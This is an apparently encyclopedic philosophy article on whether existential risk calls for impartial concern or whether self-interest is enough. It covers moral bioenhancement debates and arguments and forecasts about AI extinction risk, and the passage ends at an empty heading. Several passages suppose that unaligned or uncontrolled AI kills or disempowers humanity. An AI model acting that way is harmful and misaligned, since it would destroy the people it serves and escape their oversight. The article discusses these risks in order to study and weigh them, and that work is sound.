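# Does responding to existential risk require impartial concern, or is self-interest enough?

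## What the question asks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Nuclear war, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the standard examples. Philosophers disagree about what kind of concern people need in order to respond properly to such risks. Some think humanity will survive its own technology only if people come to care more, and more equally, about strangers and future generations. Others point out that an AI catastrophe could kill people alive today, and conclude that anyone who values their own life and family already has reason to demand strong precautions.

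A parent of two believes there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. She could support precautions, such as a law that makes companies test their systems before release or an international agreement to slow down. These precautions would have drawbacks for her, perhaps higher taxes or a longer wait for a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. Does she need to care about strangers to want the precautions?

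The question involves several kinds of concern, and "require" could mean several things. Impartial concern seems unnecessary, since a person's own children are among the people who would die in an existential catastrophe, but this reply does not distinguish them.

### Self-interest and partial concern

Self-interest is concern for how one's own life goes, including how long it lasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) covers the main rival accounts of what makes a life go well: getting what one desires, having things that are good whether or not one desires them (such as knowledge), or some mixture. The choice among them rarely matters for existential risk, because on every account death ends what makes life good. But if self-interest includes the satisfaction of every desire a person has, then every deliberate act is self-interested, even that of a soldier who throws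 himself on a grenade to save others. "Self-interest is enough" would then be true no matter what people were like. The term therefore has to be narrow enough to include a parent's fear of her own death but exclude her wish, for her children's sake, that they live.

That wish is partial concern, meaning extra concern for particular people such as family, friends or fellow citizens. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange also counts special concern for oneself as partiality. Separating the two is more useful here, since a parent may be willing to die for her children, and a childless eighty-year-old has much less of her own life to lose than a thirty-five-year-old parent has at stake in her family.

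People who say that self-interest is enough usually have both in mind. Their picture of human beings is close to what the philosopher Gregory Kavka called predominant egoism, the view that people rarely act unselfishly, and mostly do so when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when friends, family or favourite causes benefit. This is much easier to defend than the claim that everyone always aims at their own welfare, which the example of the soldier seems to refute.

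### Impartial concern, and where it stops

Impartial concern gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good matters more than anyone else's. Impartial beneficence is the disposition to help others on that basis. It does not include a willingness to sacrifice one person to save several, though utilitarians tend to endorse both. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017), Kahane, Everett and colleagues treated the two as separate dimensions of utilitarian psychology. They built a questionnaire to measure both, because the familiar trolley dilemmas test only the willingness to do harm.

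The word "impartial" is incomplete, however, unless one says toward whom and in what respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives a central place to Bernard Gert's analysis, on which a person is impartial toward a group in some respect when her actions in that respect are not influenced by which members benefit or suffer. A professor with five children can care for all five equally, judge job candidates equally on a hiring committee, and still put her own children ahead of everyone else's.

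The same holds for time. The parent might give equal weight to everyone now alive, whether in Lagos or on her own street, and no weight to people who would be born in 2150, or she might count them too. Both attitudes are impartial concern, but they can lead to very different conclusions about how much to give up for safety. Much of the disagreement about existential risk depends on which one a writer means.

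One reason to limit concern to people now alive is the person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters only through its effects on people who exist anyway. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, traces such views to two claims that many people find intuitive: an outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for some person, and existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Together, these imply that a possible person who is never born has lost nothing, so there is no loss to prevent. Versions of the view differ over whose welfare counts in full, and the one relevant here counts people now alive. On this version, a catastrophe that kills everyone is terrible because some 8 billion people die, and the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss.

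Longtermists think future generations add a great deal to the case for reducing existential risk. William MacAskill, in a reply beneath Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), defined longtermism as the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. The strong form makes it *the* key priority. The abstract of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, mentions effects thousands or even millions of years from now, a much longer time-scale than politicians or even climate scientists usually work with.

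Most people who reach longtermism do so by extending impartial concern to future people, but self-interest could conceivably lead there too. Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* argues that there is a small chance that anti-ageing treatments, or the copying of minds into computers, will let people now alive live for an enormously long time. If there is such a chance, a person's own expected well-being could depend mainly on the far future, which would give her a selfish reason to care about it. The argument depends heavily on a small probability of a very large gain, so a reader who distrusts such reasoning elsewhere should distrust it here. It does show that the distinction between present and future people is not quite the same as the one between the near and far future, since some people alive now might live into the far future.

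### The circles of concern

Around 120 CE, the Stoic philosopher Hierocles, in *On Relatives*, pictured each person at the centre of a set of concentric circles, with the human race as the outermost, and told his readers to draw the outer circles inward. Psychologists still use this image. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz and colleagues (2019) gave participants 100 "moral units" to divide among sixteen widening circles, from immediate family to all things in existence, including rocks.

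Hierocles' circles describe people's actual concern only roughly. Among Chinese participants in the four studies of *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026), concern fell from family and close friends to fellow citizens and then to foreigners. But stigmatized groups at home were at the fringe alongside foreigners, and murderers fell outside the circles altogether, so approval matters as well as distance. For a danger that would kill everyone at once, distance is what matters, and Hierocles' scheme needs another circle for people not yet born.

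Suppose the parent lives in a country of 70 million. Multiplying her 1% by the number of people in each ring gives the expected number of deaths, the average over many cases like hers:

| Who she counts | Kind of concern | Expected deaths at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Herself | Self-interest | 0.01 |
| Herself and her two children | Self-interest and partial concern | 0.03 |
| Her compatriots | Partial concern | 700,000 |
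| Everyone now alive | Impartial concern for present people | 80 million |
| Future people as well | Impartial concern without a time limit | 80 million, and all the lives that never begin |

The probability is the same in every row, so anyone who cares about any of these people has some reason to want the risk lower. This makes extinction unusual among moral problems. Putting one's own children first ordinarily conflicts with equal concern for everybody, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parental partiality and justice* (2017) is about that conflict. A parent who pays for private tuition may be helping her child get ahead of someone else's, but she cannot protect only her own child from extinction.

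How much she should be willing to pay changes from row to row. Suppose an expensive measure would lower the risk by one in a million. For her family of three, it prevents three millionths of an expected death, which would hardly justify a few minutes of her time. For everyone now alive, it prevents 8,000 expected deaths. If future people count equally and there could be very many of them, the figure is larger still, though nobody can say with confidence by how much. That larger figure is why longtermists can recommend great efforts for tiny reductions in risk.

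Catastrophes also rank differently from row to row. A pandemic that killed 99% of humanity, after which the survivors rebuilt, would be nearly as bad as extinction for people now alive, but a longtermist would regard it as far less bad. Other catastrophes are worse from a longtermist's point of view than for people now alive, including some that *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists to show that existential catastrophe is wider than extinction. In one, a world government uses advanced technology to keep itself in power forever, and most future people live very badly. Such a regime might kill few people in the parent's lifetime. If she cares only about her family, she has grounds to fear it, but much weaker grounds than she has to fear being killed.

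### What "requires" can mean

The claim that responding to existential risk requires impartial concern may be about justification, motivation or coordination. It may mean that without impartial concern, there would be no good enough reason to take precautions. It may mean that people will not in fact support precautions until they care impartially. Or it may mean that many governments and companies have to act together, and perhaps only impartial agents would do so. The answer in the parent's case is different for each.

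Concern for her family is enough to justify a good deal. A 1% risk over ten years is about 0.1% a year for each of her children. In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit x-risk"* (EA is effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can), the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda (2022) points out that bridges and planes need safety records far better than 0.1%. She can see why without a theory of what we owe to strangers. But concern for her family does not justify everything that impartial concern would. It gives her little reason to make a large sacrifice for the one-in-a-million reduction above, while a person who counts all 8 billion people may well have reason to.

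Motivation is a separate matter because people can accept an argument and remain unmoved. Nanda grants that someone can reasonably find the case for reducing these risks convincing and still not feel able to spend their life on it. He writes that his own motivation comes more easily from intellectual satisfaction and from the company of people who admire the work. If that is common, friends who take the subject seriously might motivate the parent more than greater love for her children or for humanity would. It is also unclear whether wider concern would motivate her more. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, note that sympathy stays more or less constant whether one thinks of a single sufferer or a hundred, so she may feel much the same about 80 million expected deaths as about one.

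To illustrate coordination, suppose she runs one of ten AI companies, each contributing a tenth of the risk. If she closes hers, the danger falls from 1% to 0.9%, and her family's expected deaths fall by 0.003. If all ten close under a binding agreement, she gives up the same business for ten times the protection. She might gladly sign the agreement but never close alone. An impartial director would expect closing alone to prevent 8 million deaths, and would probably do it. So in this case impartial concern can lead a director to close when concern for her family cannot, although an enforceable agreement can too.

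The example's result depends on its assumptions. If the danger instead stays at 1% unless all ten stop, the impartial director who closes alone also achieves nothing, and only the agreement helps.

### Moral enhancement and the origins of the dispute

Moral enhancement is the deliberate strengthening of moral dispositions by education, drugs, genetic selection or other means, though some writers reserve the term for biomedical methods. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, understood it as causing ourselves to have morally better motives, which Persson and Savulescu specify as stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice. They exclude anything that merely makes good deeds easier or safer to do. Swimming lessons, for example, help a person rescue others from drowning without improving her morally. Rewards and punishments do not count either, because people who behave well to avoid a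 fine have the same motives as before. By this standard, a treaty with penalties could close all ten companies without morally enhancing anyone. Writers also disagree about which disposition to target. *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017) argues for weakening self-interested motives, so that people's existing moral feelings have more influence, rather than strengthening those feelings directly.

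The dispute comes out of two literatures that developed largely separately. The first, on moral enhancement, asks what kind of people could live safely with powerful technology. Philosophers began writing about it in 2008, with papers by Douglas and by Persson and Savulescu. Persson and Savulescu later argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human motivation has to change if the species is to survive its own technology. The second is a 2022 argument among effective altruists about how to win support for AI safety work from people as they are. Nanda and Alexander thought the danger to people now alive made appeals to longtermism unnecessary, while MacAskill replied that it is risky to recruit people with a reason other than your own.

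## The argument that powerful technology calls for more impartial concern

Persson and Savulescu have defended much the same argument since 2008, but the danger at its centre has changed. Their first paper was mainly about a few malicious people who might use weapons of mass destruction. *Unfit for the Future* dwelt more on climate change, which ordinary people cause without wishing anyone harm. Persson and Savulescu, in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), also stress accidents and side effects. The 2008 paper, the book and the 2017 paper together give the following argument:

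1. It is easier to harm than to benefit to the same extent.
2. Technology widens this difference. Nuclear weapons gave a few states the power to end worthwhile life on Earth, and biological weapons could let a small group, or even one person, kill on an enormous scale.
3. Humanity cannot give advanced technology up, because billions of people need it for a decent life.
4. Human moral dispositions evolved in small groups with simple tools. They do not suit people whose actions affect the whole world for centuries.
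5. Moral education has improved these dispositions too little and too slowly.
6. So people need more altruism and a stronger sense of justice, and scientists should look for biomedical ways of strengthening both, to use alongside education.

Persson and Savulescu think moral enhancement is necessary for long-term survival but not sufficient. They admit that researchers may never find safe and effective methods, that people could misuse them, and that laws and institutions also need reform.

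Altruism and a sense of justice also differ from impartial concern. They define altruism as wanting things to go well for others for those others' own sake, so a mother can be highly altruistic but only toward her children. They rely on moral reasoning to extend altruism to strangers, future generations and even animals. Enhancement is then supposed to help people act on their conclusions.

### Ultimate harm

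Persson and Savulescu use the term "ultimate harm" for an event that makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. They regard its badness as indefinitely high because it would prevent an indefinitely large number of good lives. This valuation already gives weight to future people, unlike the person-affecting view.

Their claim that harming is easier than helping rests on two observations. First, a person can usually do more harm than good at once. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but very few will ever have the chance to save as many. Second, there are more ways to damage a working system than to improve it. A house of cards, for example, needs nearly all its cards to stand, so removing just one can bring it down.

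The bioethicist John Harris found the claim that it is easier to kill many people than to save them "totally implausible". Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, gave the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a plane carrying 290 people. Vaccination against smallpox saved far more. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that Schuringa's opportunity to save so many people was extremely rare and that someone else had to create it. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas terrorists who released the virus in every major airport could kill as many people much faster.

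Harris also pointed out that if a madman can destroy the world in an instant with a doomsday machine, someone else can save it as quickly by killing him first. But this saves the world only until the next madman or asteroid, while its destruction would be permanent. Persson and Savulescu are right about this, and it is the part of the claim that matters for existential risk. Because a defence has to work every time, there is a strong reason for precaution. But that reason is equally strong for selfish and saintly people, so it cannot by itself show that anybody needs to care more about strangers.

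### The five dispositions

That further step depends on the dispositions that Persson and Savulescu blame for humanity's failure to protect itself. The most important is limited altruism. People care about their relatives, whose genes they share, and about those they meet and cooperate with every day. They can also feel strong compassion for someone suffering in front of them. But they feel little for distant strangers, a limit that evolved because ancestors who helped indiscriminately would have been easy to exploit.

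People also have a bias towards the near future. A patient is greatly relieved when the surgeon postpones a painful operation by a day, although the delay makes the operation hardly any less likely. Persson and Savulescu think the bias is arguably irrational because her relief is out of proportion to the change in probability.

Sympathy also hardly increases with the number of sufferers, but the cost of helping does, so people give less to each sufferer as the group gets larger. Thinking carefully about the numbers can correct this a little.

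The remaining two concern responsibility. Most people accept the act-omission doctrine, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent it. Someone who would never take food from a hungry child may feel little guilt about not sending any. People also feel responsible only in proportion to their causal share. If many people wear out a lawn by occasionally walking across it, each feels less guilty than a person who ruined it alone. Persson and Savulescu suspect that both habits come from a sense of responsibility based on causation, since people do not see themselves as causes of what they merely allow.

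Of the five, only limited altruism is plainly a lack of impartial concern. The bias towards the near future also distorts decisions about a person's own life, as when she takes a small pleasure now over a larger one a few hours later. A person could weigh all strangers equally and still accept the act-omission doctrine. She could also feel no responsibility for a thousandth share in a harm, even when the victims were her own children. The weak response to numbers is closer to a lack of impartial concern, since the hundredth sufferer gets less weight than the first, but it comes from limited imagination rather than a preference for particular people. So even if all five endanger humanity, wider concern would directly remedy only one or two of them.

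Savulescu and Persson note that people have had moral teachers since Buddha, Confucius and Socrates, yet still lack the ethical skills that survival now demands. They add that the wars in Yugoslavia and the genocide in Rwanda show how quickly hatred of outsiders can return. But they also cite a calculation by the psychologist Steven Pinker that counts against them. If twentieth-century wars had killed the same proportion of people as wars in a typical tribal society, 2 billion people would have died instead of 100 million. That improvement came without drugs, whether better morals or better institutions produced it. They reply that weapons are now so powerful that a single outbreak of violence could be catastrophic. This may well be true, but it makes their case depend more on the weapons than on any lack of moral progress.

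### Climate change, pathogens and AI

*The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* separates dangers people create to cause destruction, such as biological weapons, from those that persist because people will not change their behaviour, such as climate change. AI does not fit well into either group, because its builders neither want a disaster nor simply neglect the risk, and they would be among the victims.

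| Danger | Who causes it | Main victims | Do those who cause it share the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Billions of people, each adding a tiny amount | People in poor countries and later generations | Only in part |
| Engineered pathogens | A few malicious people | People everywhere, soon after release | Perhaps, but they may not care |
| Advanced AI | Developers, and governments that let them go ahead | In the worst case, everyone alive | Yes |

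Climate change suits the argument best. Savulescu and Persson wrote in 2012 that serious damage would probably not begin until the end of the century, and that neither their readers nor their readers' children would benefit from even drastic action. Limited altruism and the bias towards the near future would then explain most of the failure to act. A sense of responsibility that depends on causal share makes things worse, because each person's emissions are imperceptible. Savulescu and Persson do not expect democracy to help. According to a theorem about juries, the majority in a large vote is almost certain to be right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but almost certain to be wrong if shared biases make each voter slightly more likely to be wrong.

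Even here, lack of impartial concern is only part of the cause. A child born in 2012 would be 88 in 2100, so on their own timetable a parent's partial concern extends to at least the start of the damage. Their main illustration is the tragedy of the commons, where the victims are the herdsmen themselves, who share a pasture and must all graze fewer cattle or starve. No herdsman gains by cutting back alone, because the others will use up the grass he saves. Greater love for his neighbours would not change this, since his sacrifice would not save them either. He lacks trust that enough of the others will cut back too, and an enforceable rule can give him that. Governments did something similar when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

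For engineered pathogens, the argument depends mostly on the ease of causing harm and the spread of technology. Australian scientists accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed almost every infected mouse, and published their method. Persson and Savulescu fear that terrorists could modify smallpox in the same way, raising its death rate from 30% to nearly 100% and making it resistant to vaccines. Symptoms take one to two weeks to appear, so travellers could spread the disease around the world before anyone noticed.

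The terrorists in this story certainly lack concern for others, but most people do not want to kill everyone, so making most people kinder would hardly reduce the danger. Suppose that one person in ten million, or 800 people in a population of 8 billion, would release such a virus if they could. If everyone took an enhancement that worked on 99% of these 800, eight would remain. Everyone else has ordinary selfish reasons to want vaccines and controls on dangerous research, because they are potential victims.

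*Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* (2017) argues that enhancement could considerably increase the threat from certain kinds of malicious people while reducing the threat from others. Someone who believes that human life contains more misery than happiness might become more willing to end it if he felt more pity for those who suffer. Persson and Savulescu themselves wrote in 2024 that if certain catastrophes lay ahead, it would be better for all human life to end painlessly beforehand, though they hope to avoid the catastrophes instead. Impartial concern therefore favours humanity's survival only when combined with a reasonably hopeful view of its future.

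AI is the hardest case for their argument. In 2011 they listed it among the technologies that might give many more people the power to destroy life on Earth. The analysis of pathogens also applies when someone uses AI as a weapon. But most worries about AI as an existential risk concern developers who lose control of a system they built for profit, prestige or the public good.

Their 2024 paper comes closest to this. It responds to William MacAskill's optimism about the long-term future, which rests on the idea that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. Persson and Savulescu largely agree but deny that this is reassuring. People who pursue small benefits for themselves and their families often harm others as a side effect, and their mistakes are much more likely to do harm than good because harm is so easy to cause. These mistakes are especially hard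 to foresee with advanced technology.

The part about side effects assumes that those who cause the harm mostly escape it. A factory owner who pollutes a river can live upstream, but the director of an AI company has nowhere to live that is beyond the reach of an AI able to kill everyone. Even if she cared only about her children, she would stop if she thought disaster was likely. Something else must explain why she continues. She may think the danger is very small, expect a rival to build the system anyway, or want the benefits enough to accept the risk to herself.

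Limited altruism does help to explain that last possibility. If the risk is 1%, she accepts that chance of dying in return for a fortune, and imposes it on 8 billion people, most of whom will get no fortune. Giving equal weight to their lives might stop her. Persson and Savulescu also suggest that partiality encourages wishful thinking, since people who want something badly for those they love tend to underestimate the harm it may do. If they are right, concern for her family could lead her to underestimate a danger to them, and better judgement would help her as much as wider sympathy.

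Nicholas Agar, a philosopher who criticizes Persson and Savulescu, thinks AI already gets too much attention. In the Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Book of Abstracts* for a June 2026 conference in Paris, he distinguishes "charismatic" extinction threats, the kind that feature in films, from uncharismatic ones such as climate change. His example of the first kind is Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. He argues that charismatic threats use up too much of humanity's limited capacity for worry. Whether or not he is right about AI, how vividly people can picture a danger affects how much they do about it, whoever the victims are, and Persson and Savulescu leave this factor out.

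### Would better reasoning do more?

Harris thinks that humans already have a strong sense of justice and mainly need to know more and reason better. Racism, for example, usually depends on false beliefs about other groups, and education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced it over the past century. He recommends more of the same, along with cognitive enhancement (drugs or other methods that improve memory, alertness or reasoning). Persson and Savulescu agree that knowledge helps, but reply that realising that racist beliefs are false does not remove every hostile reaction. Harris also says that people are lamentably bad at doing what they know they should, and knowledge can hardly cure that. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) add that moral enhancement presupposes moral reasoning, so people need not choose between the two.

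Harris also argues that catastrophes do not require wickedness. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a global village will have its global village idiots, and mentions the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Some catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes, also have natural causes that kindness cannot prevent. Persson and Savulescu replied in 2011 that they had claimed only that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger from weapons of mass destruction, not that it is sufficient, and that they had concentrated on wickedness because they were arguing for moral enhancement. By 2024 they had moved some way towards Harris's view, giving mistakes a large role and saying that cognitive enhancement may also be necessary so that people can predict the consequences of their actions more accurately.

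The two sides also disagreed about delay. The 2008 paper described scientific progress as "in one respect for the worse" until effective moral enhancement exists. Harris took this to mean that cognitive enhancement should wait, and objected that people would die in the meantime of diseases that faster science could have cured. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that slowing cognitive progress would also slow the research that moral enhancement needs. Persson and Savulescu had already said they did not want such a pause, for the same reason. But they went on to argue that technological development has been for the worse overall since about the middle of the twentieth century, as long as people cannot handle its most destructive products responsibly. Believing this while wanting faster science is odd unless research on moral enhancement can outpace research on weapons,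 and they offer little evidence that it can.

Harris's deepest objection is that goodness has no value unless people can choose otherwise. He draws on John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu reply that treatment would leave people with some freedom on either of two views of what freedom is. If freedom is compatible with causes that fully determine our choices, a person whose choices are more often determined by moral reasons is no less free than someone who is naturally good. If freedom requires that nothing fully determines our choices, no treatment can be fully effective, and some freedom remains.

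This works for a drug that makes people somewhat kinder, but less well for their "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the morally atrocious ones. They defend the machine by arguing that it would leave people extensive freedom and protect victims. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, asks whether anything that denies people the possibility of choosing to try to be good could count as moral enhancement. The machine fails their own standard, which requires an enhancement to strengthen a person's motives. It only stops her from acting on the motives she already has, much as a very effective police force would.

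### The danger of unbalanced enhancement

Agar (2015), in *Moral bioenhancement is dangerous*, accepts the goal of Persson and Savulescu's programme but distrusts its methods. He grants that we can imagine remaking everyone's moral psychology to match that of a great environmentalist such as Rachel Carson, but thinks no pill is likely to do this. A real drug would strengthen one ingredient of moral judgement, such as empathy, and leave the others as they were. Because good judgement depends on a balance among these ingredients, he concludes that trying to improve people's motives significantly by biomedical means would almost inevitably make them morally worse.

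Evidence on oxytocin, the best-known candidate drug, partly supports Agar. This hormone, which people can take as a nasal spray, increases trust and generosity. But Persson and Savulescu report experiments in which people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice one person to save a group when that person was of a different race than when he was of the same race. Making people more altruistic only toward their own group could make things worse, since stronger attachment to one's own side does little to prevent wars. Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral reflection has to accompany the drug, and have told Agar that ordinary moral judgement is far from good enough to serve as the standard.

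Drake, in *Is moral bioenhancement dangerous?*, disputes the inference, arguing that greater strength in one moral capacity can simply be strength in one aspect of morality. That seems right for small changes. Agar's objection does not refute the claim that humanity needs more impartial concern, but it gives reason to doubt that a biomedical shortcut will produce it. Savulescu's recent work has turned partly to other means. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, discusses psychedelics, virtual reality and AI. An AI that helped someone think through a moral problem would work on her reasoning, not on a single emotion, and might avoid the imbalance that worries Agar.

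### Survival and freedom

Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it (quoted in the Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good?*). Vojin Rakić supports moral bioenhancement but opposes making it compulsory, and accuses Persson and Savulescu of a "survival-at-any-cost bias". In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2021) argue that illiberal strategies for survival already inflict a degree of existential harm, since they take away people's freedom. Harris goes further and says that freedom is as precious as life, perhaps more so.

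Persson and Savulescu reply that coercion is not wrong in itself. Every society compels children to go to school and punishes theft, and they do not rule out enhancing children without consent. The reply is reasonable, but Rakić can accept laws against theft and still think that changing people's motives without their agreement is a different kind of interference. He can also say that survival matters because of the lives people go on to live, so a loss of freedom counts against any plan to secure it.

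How much a voluntary programme could achieve depends on the danger. For climate change, it might be enough to persuade a majority of voters, who could all be volunteers. Against engineered pathogens, it would be almost useless, because terrorists would not volunteer. But Daniel Lee warned at the Paris conference that psychopaths who came to power could use compulsory enhancement to subdue the population and prevent the rise of rivals. Persson and Savulescu have long accepted that imperfect people would have to develop and administer the treatment, which they call the bootstrapping problem. They think the risk is worth taking because the alternative is so dangerous. However, a government that could alter its subjects' motives and wanted never to lose power might bring about the permanent tyranny that Greaves counts among existential catastrophes.

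## The argument that danger to people now alive is reason enough

Nanda and Alexander take human motives as they find them. Both thought that effective altruists began in the wrong place when they explained their worries to newcomers. They opened with the moral claims of people not yet born, when the listener might be in danger herself. Nanda published in February 2022. Alexander made such a similar case in April that he apologised for accidentally plagiarising him. Neither wrote it out formally, but their posts come to this:

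1. There is a substantial chance that AI, or an engineered pandemic, will kill everyone within the lifetimes of people now alive.
2. Nearly everyone cares a great deal about their own survival and their family's.
3. Useful precautions cost little compared with the danger they reduce.
4. So nearly everyone already has good reason to support them, without accepting any disputed claim about strangers or future generations.

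Alexander's pitch in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* is that "if you're under ~50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". Unaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend. He contrasts this pitch with asking people whether their descendants in the year 30,000 matter exactly as much as they do. A listener who doubts that they do may stop listening before hearing about the danger.

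The argument works for Nanda, for example. In *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk* he describes himself as highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. He has some sympathy for person-affecting views and gives people in the distant future much less weight than people now alive, yet he works full-time on AI safety. He thinks a chance of at least 1% that AI causes human extinction in his lifetime, and of at least 0.1% that pandemics do, is enough to justify such work.

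His case for the AI figure starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence despite severe constraints like the energy a brain uses and the width of the birth canal. Engineers face neither, so he sees no reason why machines should stop at the human level. Gorillas survive mainly because humans want them to, and humans could end up in the same position. For pandemics, he asks the reader to imagine COVID with the 30% death rate of smallpox.

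Hardly anyone will dispute the premise about survival, although a psychology professor who commented on Alexander's post noted that people who expect an afterlife may find extinction less frightening. The least supported premise is that large efforts to prevent a disaster are reasonable even if the disaster would never have happened. Nanda calls this claim implicit and accepts that people can reasonably disagree with it. Both writers focus on the premise about the danger, and much more evidence about it is available now than in 2022.

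### How soon and how likely

Alexander relied on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Someone thirty-five today would be sixty-one in 2052, so even on that forecast the danger falls within her lifetime.

Many people now expect it sooner. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Most respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expect something like artificial general intelligence within a few years, meaning AI that would match humans at nearly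 all mental work.

It remains very uncertain when superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will arrive. In January 2026 the forecaster Eli Lifland thought there was a 10% chance that it would arrive before 2028 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2165. But the premise about timing requires only a good chance of arrival this century, and there is one according to most current forecasts.

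The chance that AI will kill everyone is much harder to estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the best-known survey of AI researchers, from 2023, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question covers more than the danger to people now alive. People could permanently lose control of the world and still live comfortably, and the question had no deadline, so part of the 5% may concern people not yet born.

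The sample may also overrepresent worried researchers. Of the roughly 20,000 invited, 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many questions were written from the perspective of people who already believe in the danger. If other sceptics refused too, the true median is lower.

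Researchers seemed calmer in a University College London poll that surveyed more than 4,200 of them in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks than benefits. Only 3% named an existential risk as their greatest worry. Anyone who fully believed in a 5% chance of everyone's death would probably name that as their greatest worry, so either the two groups surveyed differed or many researchers do not take their own estimates very seriously. Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

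Named individuals often give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, estimated 10–20% in 2022. In the Reuters story that ran as The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he says at least 10% and calls it "ridiculously high". Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, says one in three over ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, mentions two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, says about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years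 if governments and companies neither regulate AI nor agree to slow down.

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, shows that well-known figures disagree widely about the probability of AI doom. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, thinks AI doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10–20% but adds that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific when no data support it.

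She is right that nobody can calculate the probability from past cases, because there are none. People who work on AI safety also tend to have chosen the job because they thought the risk was high, so their estimates are not a fair sample. But Nanda's argument requires only that the risk be above roughly 1%, so a wild guess between 5% and 50% is enough. The more serious difficulty is that some informed people guess far lower. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and people with good forecasting records, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by AI before 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero.

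### If the risk is 0.01%

Suppose the parent has a brother who has read all this and still puts his chance of dying from AI at 0.01% over the rest of his life. That is about the same as an average American's chance of dying on the roads in a single year, and he probably does nothing about the roads beyond wearing a seat belt. Self-interest gives him a reason to approve of precautions that barely burden him, but no reason to make a real sacrifice.

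If he also gives equal weight to everyone now alive, a 0.01% risk means 800,000 expected deaths, which is worth a serious public effort. If he counts future generations too, the case may be almost as strong as at 10%. So the lower the estimate, the more the case depends on impartial concern. Nanda accepts that people who reject his thresholds may find the disputed moral claims much more important, though he thinks they should then also disagree with most of the effective altruism movement's spending on these risks.

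A commenter on Alexander's post saw this as a weakness. He argued that the personal appeal works only if the risk is at least about 1%, and that the arguments for such a figure are brittle, whereas longtermists would still treat a risk of 0.1% as one of the world's most important problems. Alexander sees this reliance on a high estimate as an advantage, because it focuses the debate on whether there is really a high chance that everyone will die soon. That seems the better thing to argue about, because new evidence can change a person's estimate of the danger, as the past year's events have done for many people. It is much less clear what would settle how much people not yet born matter.

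### Whether present and future people call for different actions

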